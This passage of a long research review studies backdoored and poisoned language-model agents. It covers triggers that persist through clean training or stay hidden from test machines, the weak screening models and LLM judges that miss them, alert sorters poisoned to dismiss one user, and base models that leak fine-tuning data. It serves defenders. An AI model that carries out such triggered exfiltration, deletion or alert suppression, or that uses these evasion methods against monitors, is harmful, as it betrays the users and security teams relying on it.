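To test the second way in, the researchers took models they had already backdoored with 50% poisoned data and fine-tuned them on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% on τ-bench and close to 100% on WebArena, while the models got better at their ordinary tasks. In a separate test, a τ-bench model's attack success rate was still 100% after 500 or 1,000 clean examples.

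A plausible reason is again that the clean data never contained the trigger. But backdoors don't always persist. Zhan and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed most of a backdoor, and *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that among agent backdoors not designed to last, some were erased and others survived. The models in the ServiceNow test also started with a very strong backdoor, because half of their earlier training data was poisoned.

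All of this training was by imitation. Developers now often add reward-based training, in which the agent attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever behavior led to success. Boisvert and colleagues did not test this, but they predicted it would not help against backdoors. An agent that leaks data and then completes the task earns the same reward as one that only completes the task.

Two later studies support the prediction. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) backdoored two coding agents built on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, then gave them reward-based training on clean tasks. The attack success rate hardly changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one.

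Hu and colleagues attacked an earlier stage of training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, roughly half a million documents, and then used only clean data to train the models to use a command line. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after training by imitation, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reward-based training. The rate was lower in smaller models, at 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion.

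These percentages are higher than the success rate for a single attempt, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted one harmful command as a success. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. The trigger was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on one particular company's machines, so the attacker would not have to deliver it. When the trigger was a rare string planted in text the agent read, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 10.5%, even with 32 attempts.

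Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor was barely visible straight after pretraining but appeared once the model had learned the format agents use to issue commands. A company that tests a base model before teaching it to use tools could therefore miss the backdoor, even if it happened to try the right trigger, so it needs to repeat the test on the finished agent.

### What the screening models caught

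A company might hope to filter out poisoned traces before training. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with two public screening models, LlamaFirewall from Meta and Granite Guardian from IBM. The table shows the percentage of poisoned traces each one flagged, followed by the percentage of clean traces it flagged by mistake:

| Screening model | Web traces, poisoned directly | Tool-use traces, poisoned directly | Web traces, poisoned environment | Tool-use traces, poisoned environment |
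|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall | 7.0% / 7.7% | 0% / 1.7% | 0% / 6.5% | 0% / 6.0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.5% / 0.7% | 0% / 0% | 0.6% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |

LlamaFirewall flagged clean traces at least as often as poisoned ones, and Granite Guardian flagged almost nothing. The paper's text gives higher rates for LlamaFirewall on directly poisoned web traces, 16.6% and 16.9%, but these differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

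Such a filter can make a company's data slightly worse while the company believes it has cleaned the data. Suppose a company applies LlamaFirewall to 200 poisoned and 3,800 clean traces, and the filter performs as it did in the first column. It removes 14 poisoned traces and 294 clean ones, which raises the poisoned share from 5.00% to 5.04%.

A better filter may still leave enough poisoned traces to plant the backdoor. If it removes 20.8% of 200 poisoned traces, about three times the best rate in the table, 158 remain. In the τ-bench experiment, 100 were enough. The largest number that failed was 80, so the filter would have to catch 60% of the 200 to get down to that level, or 80% if the attacker had planted 400. These figures apply only to that experiment, and the smaller τ-bench model might well have needed more than 158. But a detection rate on its own is a poor measure of a filter,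 because the company needs to know how many poisoned traces are left, and it can't work that out without knowing how many there were.

The researchers also used the two screening models to monitor the finished agents and stop any task that looked malicious. On τ-bench, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall reduced it from 100% to 80.9% and Granite Guardian to 95.2%. Both models check for signs such as attempts to override a model's instructions, insecure code or unethical content, none of which appear in a correctly formed tool call containing a customer's address.

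General-purpose language models from OpenAI did better in one of the two settings. In these tests the first figure is the share of harmful actions that the model caught, and the second is its false-alarm rate:

| Judge | WebArena | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% / 0% | 87.5% / 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% / 0% | 23.1% / 34.3% |

The results probably differ because few web tasks require the agent to send the user's request to another server, so a call that does this stands out. Customer service is mostly looking up personal details and passing them to tools, so one more such call looks normal. The pump manufacturer's assistant is closer to customer service. At 500 requests a day, a judge with GPT-5 nano's false-alarm rate would flag nearly 300 harmless ones, and the staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

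These judges are at least a year old, and current models may do better. The researchers think it is more important to give a judge the user's goal and the full history, so that it can check whether anything in the request called for the action. Even then, running a capable judge on every action is expensive.

The last defence tested, Watch the Weights, compares a model's internal activity with a record of normal activity. It caught every harmful task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-bench and all of them on WebArena. Its record of normal activity came mostly from general tool-calling examples, so the harmless benchmark tasks looked unusual. A company could easily make this mistake, because it might calibrate such a detector on public data before it has enough tickets of its own.

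### How far the results reach

The models in the ServiceNow experiments had 3 to 8 billion parameters and were a generation or more behind the best open models of 2026, but many companies run models of this size on their own machines. It is still unclear how well the 100-trace figure applies to other small models, and earlier work gives reason for caution. BadAgent, one of the first studies of backdoors in agents, used at most 500 poisoned examples, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that these made up half of the fine-tuning data in BadAgent's main experiments. When Li and colleagues repeated one of BadAgent's tests on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, lowering the poisoned share weakened the backdoor, especially in Qwen models.

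Syros and colleagues ran a harder test, in which newer models worked inside real coding tools instead of a benchmark's simplified ones. They added poisoned traces equal in number to 25% or 50% of the clean ones. On tasks similar to the training data, the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time at either rate. On unfamiliar software projects, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time at the lower rate and 84% to 95% at the higher one. An attack that almost always succeeds on a benchmark can therefore succeed much less often in a company's own environment.

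The Kerkoporta results are more relevant to checkpoints from strangers than to datasets from strangers. An attacker who adds a few traces to a shared dataset can't make 25% of it poisoned, but one who publishes a finished checkpoint can use as much poisoned data as they like, because nobody else sees the training data. For checkpoints, the number of poisoned examples is therefore little reassurance to a defender.

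In this harder setting, the poisoned models also scored visibly lower at first. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, and the larger model's fell from 54.3% to 47.4%. Syros and colleagues say that reward-based training recovered most or all of the loss. It brought the smaller model back to 40.9%, but the larger model stayed at 47.3%. The larger model's recovery shows only when tasks that ran out of time are left out, and the number of such tasks had doubled from 46 to 92 before the reward-based training. A company might notice that an agent is slow, but it would be hard to take this as a sign of a backdoor. The researchers think the models had simply picked up their teacher's long-winded reasoning.

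An attacker also has to know the tools. A harmful tool call works only if its name and details match what the surrounding program expects. In the benchmarks, the researchers knew the tools exactly. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoor on traces from Anthropic's Claude Code and then ran the same models in two other coding programs:

| Coding program | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
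|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97% | 91% |
| Pi | 74% | 77% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 37% | 63% |

The success rate fell furthest in Codex, which expects commands in a different form. An attacker could not easily guess the name and format of a password-reset tool that the pump manufacturer had written itself, but could guess much more about a command line, an email tool or a popular commercial help-desk product, because anyone can obtain and study the same software. This is another reason for the manufacturer not to give its assistant a general command line when a few narrow tools would do.

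The dependence on tools can also help the attacker. Syros and colleagues built a version of the backdoor that worked only when a certain tool was on the agent's list. When the tool was present, the attack succeeded 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one. When they removed the tool or used a different program, it never succeeded. Engineers often test a new model with most tools switched off, and a backdoor like this would not activate in those tests. A safer test uses the same program and list of tools as the live system, but with invented data.

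In the ServiceNow experiments, the harmful action always sent data to an outside server, so a rule that blocks unknown addresses would have stopped it. That rule would not stop the internal actions that Boisvert and colleagues also warn about, such as deleting data. One of the backdoors that Syros and colleagues built made the agent delete the folder it was working in, which requires no outside connection. At the higher poison rate, this backdoor succeeded on unfamiliar projects 84% of the time in the smaller model and 94% in the larger one. Giving the agent a disposable copy of the folder would have kept the original safe.

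## Whether further training removes a backdoor

Suppose the pump manufacturer learns, after months of use, that the checkpoint behind its assistant may contain a backdoor. If it knew the trigger, it could train the model on examples in which the trigger appears and the assistant behaves normally. Otherwise, it can use a scanner to search for a trigger, repeat its fine-tuning on a replacement checkpoint, or train the existing model further and hope the backdoor disappears. Replacing the checkpoint is the most dependable choice if a trustworthy replacement exists, but a specialised model may have no substitute.

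Early evidence on further training was discouraging. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt stated a later year. They then applied the usual safety training methods: imitation of good answers, reward-based training, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Some backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely without removing the behaviour.

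### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

In August 2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, which shares several authors with *Malice in Agentland*, tested a less direct method. The defender first adds a known backdoor to the suspect model by training it to perform a chosen action whenever a chosen trigger appears. The defender then trains that backdoor away with examples that pair the trigger with an ordinary response, in the hope that any unknown backdoor disappears too.

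The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a benchmark in which an agent runs errands, does office work and handles banking. The triggers were the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The defender's backdoor always differed from the attacker's in both trigger and action, because a real defender would not know the attacker's trigger or action. To measure detection separately from the action, the researchers also trained the agents to write a fixed phrase when they detected a trigger.

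They ran 115 experiments. After the defender had installed the second backdoor, but before training it away, the attacker's backdoor had met one of four fates:

| Outcome | What the agent does when the attacker's trigger appears | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Carries out the attacker's action in under 5% of cases and usually no longer announces the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | Still announces the trigger in at least half of cases, but has dropped the attacker's action and may carry out the defender's instead | 19 |
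| Partly preserved | Something between these outcomes and persistence | 10 |
| Persistent | Carries out the attacker's action in at least half of cases | 15 |
| No result | The defender's backdoor did not install | 15 |

The study's 56% figure excludes the 15 failed installations. That is reasonable, because a defender can test their own trigger, see that it doesn't work and try again. But a company that stopped at this point would still have a working backdoor in about one case in seven.

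Rerouting can be dangerous too. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time, and the researchers found the same effect in some backdoors they had counted as erased. They had chosen the defender's action from the same list of harmful actions as the attacker's, so a trigger that once deleted a file might now transfer money. A company could choose a harmless action instead, such as creating a calendar entry.

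Training the second backdoor away removed most of what was left. In 22 of the 40 runs, the training examples showed the agent doing its task as if the trigger weren't there, and the attacker's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of them. In the other 18, the examples showed the agent announcing the trigger, declining the action and then doing its task, and the rate ended below 5% in 14. The runs were weighted towards backdoors that had not persisted through the first step, so the results probably overstate how well the method works on the most persistent backdoors.

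The defender's own backdoor disappeared in 37 of the 40 runs and worked only 1% to 2% of the time in the other three, so a company is unlikely to be left with a backdoor it installed itself. The original model completed only 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, and training on the plainer kind of example lowered that by about 4 percentage points. Each training run fitted on a single data-centre GPU, which a company can rent.

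When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the attacker's backdoor never persisted. A company could try installing one backdoor of each type it can think of, but this would probably help less against a real attacker. The researchers think the new backdoor took over the old one through an announcement phrase that all triggers of a type shared, and a real attacker has no reason to make the agent announce anything.

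### Several backdoors in the same model

An attacker can install several backdoors in case one fails. In tests with two to four backdoors in one model, installing the defender's backdoor erased them in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). Most of the additional backdoors that survived were rerouted or partly preserved, and few persisted at full strength. Training the defender's backdoor away again left the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases, which is the relevant figure for a company that knows none of the triggers.

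In another test, the researchers assumed that the defender had already discovered one of the original triggers, perhaps from a suspicious tool call in a log. They trained that backdoor away without installing a new one, then measured the others in the same model. In 52 of 60 cases (87%), the other backdoor fell below 5%.

In the groups of three, removing any one backdoor removed the other two every time. In the other groups, removing the network-address backdoor helped least. In one model, a backdoor that transferred money on requests in French still worked every time afterward. A company that finds and removes one backdoor cannot assume that the model is clean.

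### A trigger that is missing from the test machine

The network-address trigger also shows how a backdoor can escape testing. The agent's standing instructions included the user's network address, and the backdoor activated if that address fell within a certain range. If the pump manufacturer tests its assistant on the rented server, using the server's address or an invented one, the assistant could pass every test. Once the company moves the assistant to the office network, every request might contain the trigger.

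The address range used in the experiments belongs to a block reserved for internal networks. Many companies use the same blocks, so an attacker could not use the range to target one company, but could use it to tell office use from tests on public servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists an organisation's identity, its location and the permissions it gives an agent among other possible triggers. It concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside another system.

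A trigger that is always present in daily use is easy to expose by testing under the same conditions. If the manufacturer ran its test with invented data on its own network, with the real addresses in the instructions, a backdoor triggered by a network address would show up within a few requests. A backdoor triggered by a French customer would show up only if someone thought to write in French during the test.

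The company can also leave the address out of the instructions, since a help-desk assistant rarely needs it. The model then cannot react to the address unless it appears in a ticket or a log file that the model reads.

Poorly trained backdoors are easier to catch from outside. One network-address backdoor that the researchers installed with an adapter also fired on 18% of requests from other addresses, while the two they installed by adjusting all the weights never did.

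### Why ordinary clean training does less

These results differ from those of the ServiceNow experiments, in which agent backdoors survived training on thousands of clean examples, because those examples contained no trigger. The defender's removal examples do contain one, and they teach the model to continue its task anyway. The model can also learn to ignore triggers the defender has never seen.

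In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models to remove one backdoor at a time. The backdoors made the models do things such as switch to French, write in capitals or produce a fixed sentence. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched to German also disabled the French one. A control run of the same length on clean text left every backdoor working.

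The researchers also compared how each removal changed the model's internal activity. The more a removal resembled the change needed to disable another backdoor, the less of that other backdoor remained. The rank correlation was roughly 0.9 in four of the models. However, the fixed-sentence backdoors kept working when the researchers removed others. All eight triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form.

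Three other teams compared clean training with versions of the install-and-remove method. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found that the responses of newly installed backdoors overwrote those of the hidden one, much like the rerouting in the agent experiments, and that training could then correct them all together. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, worked on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, added the defender's triggers to the poisoned dataset itself, which would suit a company that distrusts its data more than its checkpoint. The table shows the attack success rates that remained:

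| Experiment | After ordinary training on harmless examples | After installing and removing known backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 90% | 3% |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 4% |
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 41% | 6% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 24% to 88% | 1% to 7% |
| Kim and Lee, Qwen3-8B, abusive replies | 7% to 80% | 0% to 0.5% |

The middle column varies so much because clean training sometimes weakens a backdoor. Training on ordinary tasks may change the weights that the backdoor depends on, and a weakly trained backdoor is easier to disrupt. This would explain why clean training removed most of the backdoors in the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues studied. The reward-based training that followed left the rest almost unchanged, although in one test the backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12%.

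Accidental forgetting may also account for part of the 56% in the agent experiments. The researchers do not report how many of the same backdoors the same amount of clean training would have erased. The comparisons in the table include such a test, so they are stronger evidence for the method than the first step's erasure rate.

A defender may also need to guess roughly what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues installed and then removed a backdoor that made the model insult its user, but this barely weakened a hidden backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. In the agent experiments, the attacker and defender also chose different actions, but every action was an unrequested tool call, after which the agent resumed its work. That similarity probably helped the removal spread to the attacker's backdoor. The pump manufacturer should therefore install a backdoor that makes its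 assistant perform a harmless tool call, not one that only changes the wording of a reply.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

A backdoor works only if the model detects the trigger and responds with the attacker's action. Training can stop the trigger from causing that action without removing the model's ability to detect it. If the trigger is French, for example, a model trained to treat French requests like any others must still recognize the language to answer them. Other triggers, such as a location or a formal style, may also be useful for an assistant to detect.

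The agents trained to announce the defender's trigger and decline the action show most clearly that a model can recognize a trigger without carrying out the action. Three such models still announced the trigger every time and never carried out the action. They were trained to do this, so the result shows that recognition and action can be separated, but not that they usually are.

The researchers also looked inside one model that had originally transferred money when it saw an address in the chosen range. They used the J-lens, a technique that estimates which words the activity at each of a model's layers is pushing it to write. After the removal, the model responded normally to the trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the ten strongest candidates at some intermediate layers. Before the removal, though, similar words had been prominent even when the address was harmless.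 The traces may therefore reflect that the model still checks for the trigger, more than that it recognizes that particular address.

Any traces of a backdoor that survive removal could bring it back if the company trains the model again. Researchers who rebuilt the *Sleeper Agents* experiment with open Llama models found that training a model to talk like a pirate mostly stopped the triggered behaviour. When they trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. The decontamination study did not test whether its erased backdoors could return this way. Until somebody does, it makes sense for a company to make removal the last training step, after fine-tuning on its own data.

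### Larger models and attackers who prepare

The researchers could measure whether the removal worked because they knew the attacker's trigger. Without that knowledge, the pump manufacturer can confirm only that the backdoor it planted itself is gone. The removal makes the attacker's hidden backdoor less likely to work, but the assistant's permissions should stay as tight as they were before.

All the agent results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one benchmark. Iwahana and colleagues found their version still worked on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but they tested written replies, not tool use.

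Even within a single model, whether a backdoor survived depended on details that a defender cannot see. The researchers rebuilt five backdoors that had survived the first step, using the same triggers and actions but training traces from a different teacher model. The rebuilt versions worked just as well when first installed, yet the same defensive training erased four of the five. The sample is small, but it suggests that a success rate from one set of backdoors may not hold for another.

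The attackers in the decontamination study did not try to resist removal. Zhan and colleagues showed that preparing for removal can raise an attack's success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74% in a 7-billion-parameter model. They did not test a model prepared this way against the install-and-remove method, and Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the defence might design around it. Further training can even help the attacker. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that behave well when downloaded and misbehave only after the user fine-tunes them on harmless data.

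## Poisoned models that hide intruders or leak training data

The agent backdoors caused harm through tool calls, so a company could limit the damage by restricting the tools. But even a poisoned model that only returns text can help an intruder. In one experiment, models trained to sort security alerts dismissed real alerts about a chosen user. In another, models fine-tuned on private data revealed much of it to whoever had published the base model.

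### Dismissing alerts about one user

Security systems raise far more alerts than there are attacks. In the first stage of review, an analyst or a program either closes each alert or escalates it (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026). Language models could take over much of this work. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, November 2025) tests what poisoned training does to such a model.

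They created 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user's name, a line of text and a label. To poison the data, they added 100 malicious alerts about a user called Alice, all labelled benign. These made up about 9% of the combined dataset. They then fine-tuned two models on the clean and the poisoned data:

| Model | Training | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Malicious alerts about Alice missed |
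|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen argue that a security team could mistake the poisoned model for an improvement, because it is more than four times as accurate as the untrained one. In their scenario, a team tests a model for months, then replaces it with a fine-tuned version that scores better on a benchmark but has not gone through the same months of testing.

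However, the poisoned models may have called every alert benign, not only those about Alice. The untrained Qwen model never called an alert about Alice benign, and its 17.3% accuracy on the ordinary test alerts could mean that it called every alert malicious. If it did, 82.7% of those alerts were benign, and a model that called everything benign would score 82.7%, as both poisoned models did. The paper doesn't report how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models missed, so it is unclear whether the behaviour depended on Alice's name.

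The experiment is therefore good evidence that 100 mislabelled alerts can make an alert sorter miss malicious activity, and weaker evidence that they can make it miss only one user's. The difference matters because defenders could detect a model that dismisses everything by testing it with a few known malicious alerts about different users. Llama is the clearer case, since the Qwen model missed most of Alice's alerts even after clean training. The alerts were simple and all had the same structure, and the researchers want to repeat the test on real logs.

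### Closing alerts on the model's word

If the model wrongly closes an alert, nobody may ever look at it, whereas wrongly escalating one takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that closes an alert if the model labels it "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.7 or higher. A threshold like this may not stop a poisoned model, because training could make it as confident in a wrong label as in a right one.

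Every alert about the chosen user contains the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. But an attacker who publishes a model for strangers doesn't know their staff, and would have to choose a name that appears at many companies. Choosing a name would be easier for an attacker targeting a particular company.

Karlsen and Eilertsen recommend considering the model provider's reputation, being especially careful with fine-tuned models, and assessing the risks before a model makes automated decisions. These precautions are sensible, but they would not reveal a poisoned model that a company had already adopted. Karlsen and Eilertsen also warn that ordinary security testing might miss the bias.

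An independent check would give the company a chance to notice. The simplest is for an analyst to read a random sample of the closed alerts. Suppose an intruder sets off 20 alerts and the model closes them all. An analyst who reads 5% of closed alerts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and an analyst who reads 1% has an 18% chance.

A second model could read every closed alert, but it needs different training data as well as a different developer. Llama and Qwen come from different companies, yet both missed every alert about Alice after training on the same poisoned data. The cleanly trained Llama model would have caught 80% of them. Fixed rules can also help, such as one that sends an analyst every alert that names a known password-stealing program.

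A company can also test for this kind of trigger directly, because it has a list of its own users. The pump manufacturer could take ten known malicious alerts and run each one with the name of each of its 600 staff in turn, which would take 6,000 short queries. If the verdict on an alert changed with the name, that would be a warning sign. The test would miss a backdoor that also needed a codeword, a combination that Karlsen and Eilertsen suggest studying next.

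### A base model that repeats private queries

The second experiment, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, concerns the theft of training data. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker publishes the base model and puts a backdoor in it before release. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private pairs of queries and answers, and offers the result as a chat service. The publisher can't see the company's data, machines or weights, and can only send messages to the finished model and read its replies.

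Neither egress control nor fine-tuning on a machine with no network connection prevents this theft, because the data leaves later in ordinary replies.

The attack depends on the model memorising queries during fine-tuning. Some training software encourages this by teaching the model to predict the query as well as the answer. The publisher has already trained the model to repeat its training queries when a trigger appears, so after the company fine-tunes it, the same trigger makes it repeat the company's queries.

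The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word without prior information about the private dataset, and up to 94.9% with partial knowledge of the queries. Larger models generally leaked more, and the backdoor did not noticeably lower scores on general tests.

Stealing this much data takes many requests. In a test on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 15,000 replies yielded 39.6% of the training queries. At 500 requests a day, collecting that many replies from the pump manufacturer's assistant would take a month, so a limit on requests per user would slow the theft and make it easier to notice. The theft would be harder to notice on a busy public chatbot. Asking a model of the same kind without a backdoor for its training queries still recovered 9.1% of them.

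### Which defences worked

Most of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested did little. The percentages below show how closely the model's replies matched real training queries on average, unless the table states otherwise:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking for training data in different words | Raised suspicion about one backdoor, but missed another with an unnatural trigger |
| Fine-tuning for more passes over the data | Rose from 10.5% after one pass to 62.9% after ten |
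| Training an adapter instead of all the weights | Qwen: 29.8% to 30.6%; Llama: 43.3% to 40.0% |
| Compressing the finished model | Qwen: 29.8% to 30.2%; Llama: 43.3% to 46.3% |
| Adding 1,000 safety examples | Qwen: 29.8% to 33.9%; Llama: 43.3% to 39.8% |
| Differential privacy | Fell from 50.9% to 1.3% or less, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 14.0% to 4.6% or less |
| Training on the answers only | Qwen: 29.8% to 5.2% |

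Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. It nearly stopped the theft, but the model then learned little from its training.

The last row is the most useful for a company. The model still reads the query, but training no longer rewards it for predicting the query's words. Zhang and colleagues present that reward as a condition their attack requires, but they leave its removal out of their main discussion of defences. Their conclusion that no defence was satisfactory therefore sounds more pessimistic than their results.

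Companies should check this setting because defaults vary. According to the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's popular fine-tuning library now ignores the prompt by default if the data consists of prompts and completions. For chat data, the user has to turn on a separate option to train only on the assistant's messages.

### Lower recovery rates and poisoned contributions

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, found the same kind of backdoor much less effective. They recovered between 0.2% and 5.7% of the training queries nearly word for word, in several cases less than they recovered from a model without a backdoor. One of their datasets was the finance collection that Zhang and colleagues had used, so the type of data doesn't fully explain the difference. Fine-tuning for three passes instead of five probably explains some of it, since leakage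 grew with each pass in the earlier study. The 76.3% figure shows what is possible in favourable conditions and is a poor guide to what a typical company would lose.

Furukawa and Oprea also showed that data can leak even when the base model is clean. When they added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 clean ones, the share of other contributors' queries they could recover from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The best filter they tested caught 39% of the poisoned examples. Training only on the answers reduced the leakage, but poisoning still increased it slightly in most cases.

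This could affect the pump manufacturer if it later trains on emails from customers and suppliers, since one of those senders could be an attacker. The attack was weaker when the attacker could write only the messages and a clean model wrote the answers, raising recovery from the same Qwen model to 3.5%.

### Checking whether a record was in the training set

An attacker who already has a record may want to know whether the company trained a model on it, because a match could confirm that a leaked ticket is genuine or that someone is a customer. *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), found that poisoning the base model makes this easier to determine. The poisoned model fits its later training data more tightly, so it predicts text from that data unusually well.

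The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 records of personal data, such as addresses and phone numbers. They then tried to distinguish 500 records in the training set from 500 outside it. Poisoning raised the best accuracy from 78% to 90%. When the attacker allowed false alarms on only 1% of the records outside the training set, poisoning raised the share of training records identified from 19% to 62%.

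Even so, a match may be wrong if the attacker tests many candidates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate records were in the training set. At these rates, the attacker would identify 62 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so only 38% of the matches would be real.

The attack also requires more than stealing queries does. The attacker needs the candidate records before publishing the base model, and later needs numerical scores showing how well the finished model predicts each text. A service that returns only text doesn't provide those scores. Training an adapter instead of all the weights cut the share of records identified from 62% to 11%. Differential privacy also weakened the attack, but made the model almost unusable.

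Rashid and colleagues also tested whether Llama 2 could complete personal records from their opening words. It completed 32 of 500 when poisoned and 8 when clean. When each record appeared five times in the training data, the poisoned model completed 245. Help-desk data often contains such repetition because the same forms and signatures appear in many tickets.

### What would help an intruder

None of these experiments used a company's real support tickets, so their value to an intruder is partly a matter of inference:

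| Private data | How an intruder could use it | What the experiments support |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' support tickets | Learning which software the company uses; writing convincing messages to staff | Inference: the recovered queries were general instructions and finance questions |
| Host names (the names of machines) | Finding targets for lateral movement | Inference: nobody tested them, but they recur in many tickets |
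| Names and phone numbers | Impersonating an employee to the help desk | Researchers recovered some personal records; their use in a break-in is inference |
| Passwords and access keys | Logging in directly | Researchers tested planted secrets, with very different results for weights and code |

Malicious code was far more effective than poisoned weights at stealing passwords and keys. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recovered none of their planted secrets with the kind of weights-only backdoor that Zhang and colleagues built, but more than 98% when the victim ran malicious code supplied with the model. A company that refuses to run custom code therefore avoids the more dangerous attack.

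Training on answers only does not protect secrets in the answers. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on bank customers' questions, with invented four-digit codes in some of the answers. If the code also appeared in the question, the model learned to copy it and hardly memorised it. After 64 repetitions, the correct code typically ranked below 4,300th among the 10,000 possibilities when the researchers then hid it from the question. If the code appeared only in the answer during training, it typically ranked first after 16 repetitions.

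These models had no backdoor, and the codes were artificial, but the result probably applies to help-desk data. A technician's reply is riskier to train on if it gives a password that the ticket doesn't mention. Removing secrets from only the tickets before training could therefore make the model more likely to memorise the copies left in the replies.

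## Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models

The pump manufacturer wants to know whether its checkpoint contains a backdoor before it connects the assistant to anything. A malware scanner looks for code, such as a known harmful program or a function call that doesn't belong in a model file, so it can't detect a learned backdoor, which contains no code.

Trying the model on ordinary requests is also likely to miss the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models that produce one fixed sentence when a trigger appears. When given 57 prompts without the trigger, 35 of the models never produced the sentence. Using more prompts improves the odds only slowly. If a backdoor fired by accident once in 1,000 ordinary prompts on average, a company would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and somebody would still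 have to recognise the output as a sign of a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on three signs they found in poisoned models.

### Three signs of a backdoor

The first sign is in the model's attention, which sets how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the tokens of the user's request attend little to them. The trigger also makes the model's output more predictable. A request for a poem normally has many possible continuations, but with the trigger there may be only one. Both effects were weaker in models that wrote insecure code when triggered, because the request still determined which program to write.

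The second sign is that poisoned models repeat their poisoned training examples. When a model is given only the part of its chat template that comes before a user's message, it writes the message itself, often reproducing one from its training. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family.

These rates may be unusually high, because about half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed-sentence models contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues installed backdoors with a far smaller share of such examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used the trigger in about 5% of the training examples for their backdoors. They looked for leaked examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

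Third, part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

### From leaked text to a working trigger

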